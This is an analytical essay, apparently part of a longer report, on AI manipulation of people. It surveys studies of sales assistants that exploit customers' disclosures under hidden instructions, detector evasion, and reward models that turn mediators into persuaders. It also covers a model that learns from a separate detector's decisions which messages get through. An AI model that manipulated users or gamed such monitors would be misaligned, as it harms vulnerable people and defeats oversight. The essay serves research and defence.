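A detector that recognises familiar tricks may be little help in finding others. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI assistants of the kind that companies put on their websites. In one scenario, a traveller who is very short of money asks an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without special instructions, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When hidden instructions told it to promote the voucher, it gave the traveller's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

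Jiang and colleagues collected 619,600 replies from 15 models to customers who said they were distressed, short of money, badly informed or without anyone to talk to, or who said the opposite. They then trained small classifiers to distinguish replies that exploited such a disclosure from ordinary sales talk. Given one reply of each kind, classifiers trained on all four types of disclosure scored the exploitative reply higher 84% of the time. When classifiers had the same amount of training on only three types, the figure for the fourth was 73%.

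The assistants favoured a different tactic for each weakness, which may explain the drop. They offered distressed customers emotional relief, told customers short of money that a cost was a saving or an investment, and told lonely customers they could rely on the assistant. A classifier trained without examples of the last tactic would guard poorly against it, and a manipulator who reversed the classifier would be unlikely to discover it.

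A manipulator could write thousands of drafts and keep the ones that a manipulation detector flags most strongly. But this search would exploit the detector's errors, turning up messages that it wrongly flags, such as clumsy threats that look manipulative but persuade nobody. When Williams and colleagues filtered training data, their model similarly learned harmful replies that the filter wrongly passed.

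To find tricks that work, a manipulator needs to know how people respond, and detectors that label language are bad at predicting this. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people discussed an everyday question with GPT-4o and rated how true a related statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after. GPT-4o then labelled the conversations using instructions from earlier research on manipulation. Its labels were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved, with a correlation of −0.02 using the instructions from MentalManip, a well-known dataset, and 0.04 using those from *CLAIM*.

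Four models did better at predicting each person's later rating, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46 for the change in belief. The predictions were still rough, as GPT-4o's typical error was about 20 points and the changes themselves typically varied by about 22. The models also read the finished conversation, whereas a manipulator has to predict the effect of a message before sending it. Even so, the mediator's developers should worry more about a component that predicts how the council will react than about one that labels sentences as guilt trips.

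### How well models recognise manipulation

Language models did poorly in early tests of recognising manipulation. In *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) had people label 4,000 dialogues from film scripts and tested GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, on dialogues where all three annotators had agreed. It classified 65.7% correctly, or 72.4% after seeing three examples. About 69% of the dialogues were manipulative, so labelling every dialogue manipulative would have been more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo was without examples. The model wrongly flagged 312 of 899 non-manipulative dialogues, and Wang and colleagues noticed that it tended to mistake swearing for manipulation.

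If the river mediator's detector made errors at those rates, it would be less effective both at blocking manipulative answers and, if reversed, at selecting them. About 6% of the answers it let through would manipulate someone, instead of 1.7%, and about 33% of the answers it flagged would do so, instead of 69%.

In *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on the film dialogues, conversations from web videos and courtroom exchanges. They also trained three small models on each type of dialogue, with extra examples and explanations written by a larger model.

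| Share of correct answers | Films | Web videos | Courtrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 69% | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 72.6% | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.6% | 62.7% | 63.0% |
| Best small trained model | 78.6% | 81.2% | 91.3% |

GPT-5 Chat missed more than half of the manipulation in the courtroom dialogues but was nearly always right when it reported some. The small models' advantage suggests that much of the difficulty is learning what a particular group of annotators counts as manipulation. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) found a related weakness in six models from around 2024. It used only 401 examples and reports average accuracy of 84% for replies that risked physical injury but 71% for replies that undermined people's ability to decide for themselves.

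Newer models also did badly in the study of sales assistants, where half of the replies in each test were exploitative. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash, which received no training for the task, classified about 62% of the replies correctly. The best of the trained classifiers got 79% right from the reply alone and 83% when it also read the customer's message.

Jiang and colleagues also replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite. In 4,226 cases, this changed whether the reply counted as exploitative. A classifier that saw only the reply could do no better than chance on these cases, while one that also saw the customer's message was right 96% of the time. This supports premise 3, though the classifier needed to know only one thing about the listener, which the customer had volunteered in a single sentence.

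The 62% figure probably understates what language models can recognise. Jiang and colleagues got their labels from two older models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which were given the company's goal and checked whether each sentence used the customer's disclosure. On replies where two human annotators agreed, the models' shared verdict matched theirs 96% of the time. A mediator that writes its own messages also has access to its own goal, so it may be better placed than an outside judge to recognise exploitation.

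### Writing without recognising

Gemini-3.6-Flash was poor at recognising exploitation but readily produced it. It judged replies by Gemini models correctly only 57.6% of the time. When its instructions included a sales goal and customers said money was tight, the share of its replies that exploited the disclosure rose by 21.6 percentage points more than when customers said money was no problem.

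Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had the same difficulty while building a chat window that warns people about manipulation. They instructed Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to steer users towards a harmful belief, using a list of 17 tactics. They first had a separate language model try to identify the tactics and hidden aims in Gemini's replies. Its agreement with two human annotators, corrected for chance, was between 0.01 and 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49. Smith and colleagues therefore had Gemini choose its tactic before writing each reply, and based the warnings on those choices.

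The model used the list of tactics to plan its manipulation, and the window explained that manipulation to the user with the same list. The same knowledge therefore helped both attack and defence, as premise 4 would predict. But the manipulating model could already write fluently and had been given a goal, which a list of tactics does not provide.

A broader hypothesis is that language models learn to produce good work without fully understanding it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a dialogue or summarising an article. On ten sets, at least one model was better than people at writing answers but worse than people at picking the right answer from a list, and on seven, both models were. GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the wrong ones were obviously off the subject, but did so only 19% of the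 time when they were subtly wrong. These models are now old, and none of the tasks concerned manipulation.

This evidence doesn't refute premise 4, which is that a model able to recognise manipulation and choose its messages is also able to manipulate. A counterexample would have to recognise manipulation well and be free to choose its messages, but still be unable to manipulate. A model that manipulates well but recognises manipulation badly doesn't meet those conditions, and neither does one that persuades people without first finding out what they think.

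The trained classifiers come closest to recognising manipulation without being able to manipulate. The most accurate one in the sales study was based on DeBERTa, a small language model designed to classify text rather than write it. It can recognise most exploitative replies but cannot write any. It also cannot choose which messages to send, so it shows only that recognition alone is not enough to manipulate. If someone connected it to a model that writes sales pitches, that model could use the classifier's scores to pick the most exploitative pitch, subject to the limits on reversal.

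The examples used to train such a classifier may be more dangerous than the classifier itself. DeBERTa learned from several thousand replies, half of them exploitative, and a developer could train a chatbot to imitate that half. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could use their film dialogues to build manipulative chatbots for scams.

### Teaching children about minds

*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (Ding, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether learning about minds leads children to deceive. The participants were three-year-olds who had not lied in a hiding game, even though lying would have won them a treat. Some then had several training sessions about mental states, such as what someone with a false belief will think, while the others had training about physical concepts. Afterwards, the children who had learned about minds began to deceive their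 opponent consistently, and did so significantly more than the others. The effect lasted more than a month.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between theory of mind and lying, because the researchers chose which training each child received. The training taught the children how beliefs work but not how to lie. They already wanted the treat, and they used what they had learned to get it by lying, much as premise 4 describes.

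But the game rewarded deception and made it almost harmless, so it gives little evidence of how the same children would behave when a lie could hurt a friend. The lie was also very easy, since a child only had to indicate the wrong hiding place. Knowing that someone can have a false belief is enough for that, but not for working out which true sentence will make a town council forget about a fee. The trial shows that learning a little about minds can enable a learner to carry out a simple deception if that knowledge was all it lacked.

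### Learning from bad examples

If recognising bad behaviour helps a system avoid it, showing a model bad examples in training might be useful. The best evidence on this concerns toxic language and other traits, which are only proxies for manipulation.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. When they removed the most toxic documents, the models wrote less toxic text but became worse at identifying it. When they removed the least toxic documents instead, the models became better at identifying toxic text. The same examples therefore taught models both to recognise toxicity and to produce it. This fits premise 4 but gives no reason to expect exposure alone to make a model behave better.

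Training a model on toxic text can help make it less toxic when combined with a later correction. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made the models more toxic at first, but it also made toxicity easier to separate from other features of their internal activity. The researchers then shifted that activity away from toxicity while the models wrote. After this correction, models trained on about one-tenth 4chan text were less toxic than corrected models trained on none, and the correction damaged their general abilities less.

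This is close to what the argument implies, since a model that represents something clearly is easier to steer away from it. But the developers did the steering, and, as with the reversed detector, they could presumably have shifted the activity in the opposite direction to make the models more toxic.

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) shifted models both towards and away from a trait. They identified patterns of internal activity that corresponded to malice, flattery and making up facts, and found that strengthening a pattern made a model show the trait. They then trained models on data that would normally teach them one of these traits. When they strengthened that trait's pattern throughout training and stopped afterwards, the models picked up much less of the trait.

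An instruction can have a similar effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on replies written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, while telling it that it always spoke Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, the model still wrote in capitals but answered in English. This is probably because the instruction already made the model answer in Spanish, so training did less to make Spanish a habit. The strengthened patterns in the other study probably work the same way.

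Both techniques affect a model's disposition without teaching it to recognise anything, and both rely on something it has already learned. Telling a model to speak Spanish, for example, achieves nothing unless it knows Spanish. To use these techniques against manipulation, developers would need a model that already represented manipulation well enough to produce it on request.

The results may not carry over, because toxic language is often recognisable from the words alone, while manipulation depends more on the listener. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence of this difference. They trained Llama-2-13B separately on each of seven existing datasets, most of them about toxic language and the rest about stress, depression and suicide. Without this training, the model detected manipulation in the film dialogues with 69.6% accuracy. With it, accuracy was between 69.1% and 72.7%, depending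 on the dataset. Training on the film dialogues themselves raised accuracy to 76.8%.

### One disposition or several

On this argument, a trustworthy mediator has persuasive skill and is disposed not to misuse it. Some evidence supports the idea that skill and disposition can be separate. *CogManip* scored 13 models for manipulation in simulated conversations. The four highest scorers were all among the top five models on a public ranking of general ability. The other model in the top five, GPT-5.4, ranked second for ability but scored significantly lower for manipulation. In the sales study, GPT-4.1-mini promoted the company's choice in 66.9% of replies when openly told to, while the much newer GPT-6.1-sol did so in 2.1% at most. The newer model almost certainly could write a sales pitch, so its low rate probably reflects its disposition.

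However, a model that behaves well in one task may not in another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six leading models in 13,590 scenarios across six environments. In one, a seller answered questions about a product that might be defective. In another, a debater tried to persuade a panel of AI jurors of something false. In a third, two agents could each claim more of a shared resource by exaggerating how much they valued it.

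In each of the first five environments, they ranked the models by how much each manipulated when its instructions permitted it, then compared the rankings for every pair of environments. The average correlation over the ten pairs was 0.055, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and four were negative. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative as a seller.

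With only six models, chance often produces correlations of 0.4 or more in either direction for a single pair. The average correlation is more stable, but a weak general tendency to manipulate is still possible. The environments also measured different things. In the debates, the score was how far the jurors' beliefs moved, which depends on skill. In a game about a shared fund, the score was how much a model kept for itself, which it could do without sending anyone a message. A skilled debater isn't necessarily greedy, so the low average partly results from how Zaman and colleagues defined manipulation.

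The causes of the behaviour also differed between environments. Where models could misstate facts, it depended mostly on how hard it was to succeed honestly. Instructions and real penalties mattered more where models could misrepresent what they would do or act against someone's interests. In the bargaining game, a penalty large enough to make lying unprofitable nearly eliminated lying by five of the models but hardly affected Llama 3.3. Zaman and colleagues used the results from the first five environments to correctly predict what would matter most in the sixth.

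In that sixth environment, a model sorted a manager's email under hidden instructions that discouraged it from passing on messages about a certain topic, such as billing complaints. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never buried such messages, even when its instructions permitted it, but it was only average in the environments where models could misstate facts. When the instructions forbade models to let the topic affect their decisions, Llama 3.3 was still about 20 percentage points more likely to bury messages on that topic than other messages. The difference was below six points for each of the other five models.

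Developers therefore can't infer from a model's honesty about products or emails that it would mediate honestly. The subject and the country may also matter, since Akbulut and colleagues found that a single model's results differed between finance, health and public policy, and between Britain, the United States and India. The mediator's developers would have to test it on disputes like the one over the river, including ones where honest mediation is unlikely to produce an agreement.

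### A detector in a separate system

Developers could put the detector in a separate system from the model that writes the messages. The model would then not need to reliably tell manipulative messages from others, and the detector could not send any messages. Premise 4 need not apply to either system alone, although it still applies to the two together.

Separation also means the detector gains nothing from a signature, and developers can test it on messages the writer has never produced. But the writer could still learn from the detector's decisions. In the ten-answer example, the detector flags 26% of the risky answers, so a writer that submitted them for approval would find a flagged one after about four attempts. It could then record the blocked answers and use them wherever nobody was checking. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting attempts and hiding the decisions from the writer,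 but this makes it harder for the writer to improve a rejected draft.

The main weakness of separation is that whoever controls both systems can reverse the rule. In the sales study, the company that runs the assistant also wants the customer manipulated. Jiang and colleagues therefore suggest that someone else run the detector, such as the platform that hosts the assistant, a consumer-protection agency, or the customer through a browser extension. None of them would need to see the company's instructions. The researchers' classifiers recognised exploitative replies about equally well whether or not the company had told the assistant to hide its goal. But when the goal was hidden, a classifier trained on openly stated goals could hardly tell whether the company had caused the sales pitch or the assistant had made it unprompted.

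These classifiers failed most often with customers who had revealed a weakness, where failure matters most. Among replies from the open models they had trained on, they missed 15% to 29% of the exploitative ones sent to these customers, but only 8% to 16% of those sent to customers who had said the opposite. Comforting replies to an anxious customer also mention the anxiety, which may be why they are easily confused with exploitative ones. The frightened downstream council would probably be a hard case for the same reason.

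A separate detector can also warn people instead of blocking messages. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, 488 people asked the manipulating model for advice. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. This group could then open any reply to see which phrase used a tactic and how it might be affecting them. On average, their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's goal than those of people who saw no warnings.

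These warnings came from the manipulator's own plans, which a real manipulator wouldn't share, so the experiment shows what warnings could achieve with a far better detector than the one Smith and colleagues built. It also had no group that received only a general notice or incorrect labels, so some of the effect may have come from learning that the chatbot couldn't be trusted. A general notice would make people doubt an honest mediator too.

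The two towns could run their own detector and let the company supply only the mediator. To assess the drought summary, the detector would need access to what the downstream councillors had said about the summer when the taps ran dry. The towns would then have to decide who could see its results, because the upstream town could learn from a list of blocked messages which sentences were most likely to bypass the downstream council's judgment.

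## What the answer implies for which abilities to develop first

The two towns can run their own detector only if someone has built a good one by the time a company offers them a mediator. That depends partly on what researchers work on and what funders pay for. But if a trustworthy mediator must be able to manipulate, researchers can't build one before AI has that ability, however they plan their work.

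### Protection before danger

Differential development means trying to make protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002) because he thought nobody could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential. But governments and researchers can still influence which technologies come first. For instance, he wanted them to speed up work on vaccines and antiviral drugs and slow down work on biological weapons. He thought advances that help attack and defence equally were neutral for security, unless responsible countries made them and so gained a lead over their enemies.

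In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) suggest delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it. They compare this to promoting low-emission technologies to limit climate change. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, for example by training a mediator not to misuse its skill. Defensive technologies, such as the towns' own detector, protect people from the risky technology without changing it. Substitutes, such as the program that compares the towns' ratings of water plans without modelling anyone, offer similar benefits with less risk. A later version of the paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach.

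The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. *Back-fire Risks*, from a Cooperative AI Foundation course, gives the example of seat belts. Traffic deaths depended on how soon seat belts followed fast cars, but the importance of seat belts might have been hard to predict before the first accidents. Manipulation is easier to foresee, because people have always had to deal with human manipulators. Changing the timing is harder if the protective technology and the dangerous one use the same skill.

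### Skills that help both sides

In *Project ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden expects AI to become much better than people at persuasion, partly because it will have had far more conversations than any human. AI could also help people forecast events, settle hard questions and notice dishonest tactics, but it isn't clear that this help will arrive before the problems do. He therefore wants researchers to speed up the development of these helpful abilities.

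Many of these abilities are useful for both cooperation and manipulation. Dafoe and colleagues' *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that understanding others helps an agent cooperate with them, but also helps it find their weaknesses. An agent that learns to send messages others trust can use the same ability to deceive them.

Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless propose that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability usually do more good than harm, partly because gains in coercive ability tend to cancel out. If two chess players both train, neither gains much of an advantage, whereas two people who both get better at cooperating both benefit. This reasoning is weaker for AI that manipulates people, because the councillors don't become harder to manipulate when a company improves its mediator. They would need an AI system of their own, so the argument supports giving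 the public defensive tools more than it supports improving mediators.

Dafoe and colleagues also ask which abilities help cooperation more than coercion. They suggest "cheap talk", meaning messages that take no resources to send, because listeners can ignore a channel that does them no good. But councillors who don't notice how the order of a mediator's sentences affects them have no reason to ignore the mediator. Other suggestions are reputation systems, trusted mediators and hardware that can verify observations, which *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) also recommends. A tamper-proof river gauge helps cooperation more than coercion because it makes honest reports more believable and dishonest ones easier to expose. A mediator does so only if the towns have good reason to trust the mediator, and a gauge can't give them that reason.

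The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that nobody yet has a clear answer to what differential development would mean for cooperative AI.

### A mediator that predicts agreement

The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that helps a small group write a statement all its members can accept, shows what kind of knowledge a successful mediator uses. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on 5,734 people in Britain and reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

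*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI mediation system works. Each member of a group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts a number of group statements, for example 32. A second model, the reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each draft. The system converts these predictions into rankings, holds a simulated election and shows the group the winner or a few of the top drafts. The members vote and write criticisms, which the system uses to produce a revised set.

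*Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that people preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups disagreed less after discussions with the AI mediator, but not after discussions without a mediator. In tests of the system's parts, the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a predecessor that also did better with its final ranking step than without it.

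So a large part of this mediator's success comes from predicting how particular people will react to particular wordings, which is the knowledge that premise 3 requires. An invented example shows how the same predictions could serve a manipulator. Suppose the machine drafts three statements for three downstream councillors:

- **Metered:** "We should pay for stored water only in the weeks when we receive it."
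- **Fixed:** "We should pay a fixed fee every year."
- **Fixed, with a reminder:** "Our taps must never run dry again, so we should pay a fixed fee every year."

The reward model predicts that all three councillors would rank the plain fixed fee last. Two would rank the fixed fee with the reminder first and the metered plan second, and the third would reverse those two. The fixed fee with the reminder therefore wins the election by two votes to one. Without the reminder, the fixed fee would have lost to the metered plan by three votes to none.

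This result can occur without anyone intending it, because the machine searches for whatever the group will endorse. But if the upstream town controlled the machine, it could produce the same result on purpose by allowing only drafts with a fixed fee and picking the one councillors would like best when frightened. Someone who wanted to protect the councillors could use the same predictions to find that the reminder had reversed the outcome, and then remove the reminder. The councillors still vote on the real statements, but this protects them only if they notice how the reminder affects them.

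The Habermas Machine does differ from a persuader, because its reward model predicts whether someone with a given opinion will agree with a statement, not how to change that opinion. *Habermolt* (2026) gives AI a larger role. It notes that people who use an AI mediator still have to read, write and return to the discussion, so it has AI representatives deliberate for them. To do this well, a representative has to predict what its own person would say, which requires better models of people.

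### Where persuasive power comes from

Differential development would be easier if persuasive skill came mostly from training that developers could choose to leave out. The best evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, including GPT-4.5 and other leading models of early 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

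The table shows how much various changes increased the models' effect on opinions. Post-training is the training developers do after a model has learned from a large body of text.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | +1.59 | Larger models were more accurate when post-training was the same |
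| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | +3.50 | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| A reward model choosing the replies of Llama models | +2.32 | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| Training Llama models on persuasive conversations | +0.26, not significant | 4.9 points more accurate claims |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence | +2.29 | 62% accurate instead of 78% for the newer GPT-4o |
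| Information about the individual participant | +0.43 | Not given |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. The Habermas Machine also uses one model to write drafts and another to predict how people will respond. Developers can turn a mediator like this into a persuader by training the second model to predict changes in opinion instead of agreement.

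These results suggest that developers can partly separate persuasive skill from general ability. The difference in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size was larger than the predicted gain from a hundred times as much computing power. But a model would still be persuasive without persuasion training. Leading models without it moved opinions by an average of 9.8 points, compared with an estimated 15.9 for a system that combined the most persuasive choices.

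The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. The most persuasive combinations made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. The inaccuracy may have been a side effect, because telling a model to use made-up information increased its inaccurate claims without making it more persuasive.

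However, a frightening but true summary would not lower either accuracy figure. The small effect of personal information also doesn't show that knowledge of individuals is harmless. If personal information moved one person in fifty by an extra 20 points and nobody else, the average gain would be only 0.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues think their results favour theories that people respond to messages in similar ways, but such a small average is also compatible with a few people being very easy to target.

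### If the argument holds in full

If all four premises are true, delaying the dangerous ability means delaying the mediator, and safety depends on the mediator's disposition and on who controls it.

A developer who accepted this would treat an AI mediator as potentially dangerous from the start. Before making it more skilful, the developer would test whether it stays honest when dishonesty would win an agreement, and limit who can copy it, retrain it or change its instructions. A funder would pay for these tests and for security rather than for mediators that secure more agreements.

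This work doesn't necessarily make AI more dangerous. Finnveden distinguishes giving AI models new abilities from learning to use their existing ones more effectively, and he feels much better about the second. Today's models can already persuade people. If developers learn how to make a model use that skill only for honest explanation, they add little to what a manipulator could do with the same model.

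Relying on disposition is risky because other people can change it. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o once the researchers added their reward model. Anyone with modest resources could do something similar to a published mediator, whatever disposition its developers had given it. Control of a mediator can also pass to other people when a company is sold or a new council is elected. In Bostrom's terms, the mediator would be a neutral technology, and an advantage only while responsible people had the best version.

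The Cooperative AI Foundation concludes that developers should be very careful about improving AI's ability to influence others until they are confident that they can align AI (make it pursue the goals they intend). Models become more persuasive as they grow, even without persuasion training, which weakens this reason to wait. Pausing work on mediators alone would certainly delay their benefits but would only slightly delay the danger. Building powerful mediators and keeping them unpublished while working on their disposition seems more useful than not building them.

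### What a threshold should measure

Some AI developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the developer takes extra precautions. For manipulation, the choice of measurement matters because a model's success when told to manipulate measures its capability, while how often it uses manipulative tactics without being told to is closer to a measure of its disposition.

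Google published results on Gemini 3 Pro's ability to manipulate in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework. Akbulut and colleagues later expanded on those results and added figures on how often the model used manipulative tactics, which are the main evidence on its disposition to manipulate. The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, like the AI Act, instead defines harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes.

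How many people a model manipulates depends on its capability (how often its attempts succeed) and its disposition (how often it tries). Suppose model X tries to manipulate in one conversation in 1,000 and succeeds in 20% of its attempts, while model Y tries in one conversation in ten and succeeds in 5%. In a million ordinary conversations, X manipulates 200 people and Y manipulates 5,000. If a swindler makes both models try in every conversation, X manipulates 200,000 people and Y manipulates 50,000. A limit on capability would stop X, and a limit on disposition would stop Y. Counting only the harm from ordinary use would make X look safer, although it would be much more dangerous if misused.

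Akbulut and colleagues have practical reasons for measuring attempts as well as outcomes. Developers can observe a model's behaviour before releasing it, but they can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment to test whether the model can cause it. In their study, attempts didn't consistently predict success, so developers can't rely on measuring attempts alone. The study's measure of success also counts every change of mind, whether the model achieved it by manipulation or by good arguments.

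A threshold based only on such a measure would flag an honest mediator that corrected the councillors' mistake about droughts. If the argument holds in full, any capability threshold will eventually flag every mediator good enough to trust. Developers could still use the threshold to decide when to increase security, but they would need evidence about the mediator's disposition to decide whether to let the towns use it.

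### If recognition is enough

If premise 4 fails instead, a system can recognise manipulation reliably without being able to carry it out. Developers could then build detectors first and share them widely, including with people who don't trust AI companies. A funder would pay for examples of manipulation, for tests on people with different weaknesses, and for independent organisations to run detectors separately from the mediators they check.

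Finnveden recommends a method, which he credits to Tom Davidson, for training such detectors to recognise arguments that persuade people whether or not the conclusion is true. For example, researchers could have people judge statements about rivers that the researchers know to be true or false. Suppose river records raise belief in true statements by 20 points and in false ones by 5, while vivid memories of a drought raise belief in both by 15. The detector would learn to flag the vivid memories, because they don't help people tell true statements from false ones.

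This method doesn't require anyone to define manipulation, but it needs questions with known answers, such as how often the river runs low. How much the town should pay to avoid two dry weeks may not have a known answer. Finnveden hopes that lessons from the first kind of question will carry over to the second. Even if they do, a detector trained this way might block a vivid warning that a complacent council needed to hear.

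Another reason to start early, besides the threat of manipulation, is that organisations need years to earn a reputation for reliability. Opponents can also agree on a method more easily before they know whom its verdicts will favour. The upstream and downstream towns could both accept a detector today, but once it had flagged three of the upstream town's letters, that town would have a motive to call it unreliable. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that as AI takes over more research, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong truth-finding tools quickly. Starting early may then help more with earning trust than with building detectors.

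Sharing a detector also helps people who want to evade it, since they can rewrite a message until it passes. Honest users pose a less obvious danger. Finnveden worries that people will ask their AI assistants to protect them from views they find repugnant, even if those views are correct, and that communities will press their members to do the same. The downstream council, for example, could set its detector to block anything that made the drought seem less frightening, and would then never learn about the nine good summers. Public detectors would therefore need to show people what they had flagged and why, and let them read it anyway.

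### If a better objective is enough

The last possibility is that developers can make a mediator reliable without giving it a separate ability to recognise manipulation, either by removing the incentive to manipulate or by training for a positive standard such as honest explanation. Developers could then keep improving mediators as long as they never trained them to win people over. They would reward a mediator when the councillors understood the agreement, and would not collect data on which messages changed opinions. Shah prefers directing AI towards physics and engineering instead of sales and marketing, which is a broader version of this policy, though it would also exclude mediators.

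The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give this some support. Training on persuasive conversations made the Llama models' claims more accurate without making the models significantly more persuasive. Choosing replies by their predicted effect on opinions made the models more persuasive and less accurate.

*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Finnveden, 2024) suggests a measure of progress called asymmetric persuasion, which compares how well an AI can persuade people of true things with how well it can persuade them of anything. If two AI mediators each raise belief in true statements by 12 points, but the first raises belief in false statements by 10 points and the second by only 2, a funder should prefer the second. Finnveden also suggests questioning people about a topic after they have talked to an AI about related ones. If they do worse than before, the AI may be misleading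 them even if each of its sentences is true.

However, as he points out, it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. Developers who compete for customers will be tempted to use the easier measure. The Habermas Machine's success makes the temptation stronger, because its designers built it "with the goal of maximizing group approval ratings", and predicting approval was the step that helped most. A rival system that didn't predict approval would probably write statements that people liked less.

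Some critics doubt that approval is the right goal even for an honest mediator. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. It adds that participants must be able to trace, contest and change how a system represents them. A mediator could meet these demands by showing each councillor which of their remarks led to each part of the draft. Councillors could then see more easily that the mediator had turned one councillor's remark about dry taps into the opening line.

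Customers can also change what developers compete for. The towns could pay the company the same amount whether or not they sign the agreement, and offer a bonus if an independent examiner finds that both councils understand its drawbacks as well as its benefits. The company would then lose no money if a well-informed council turned the agreement down.
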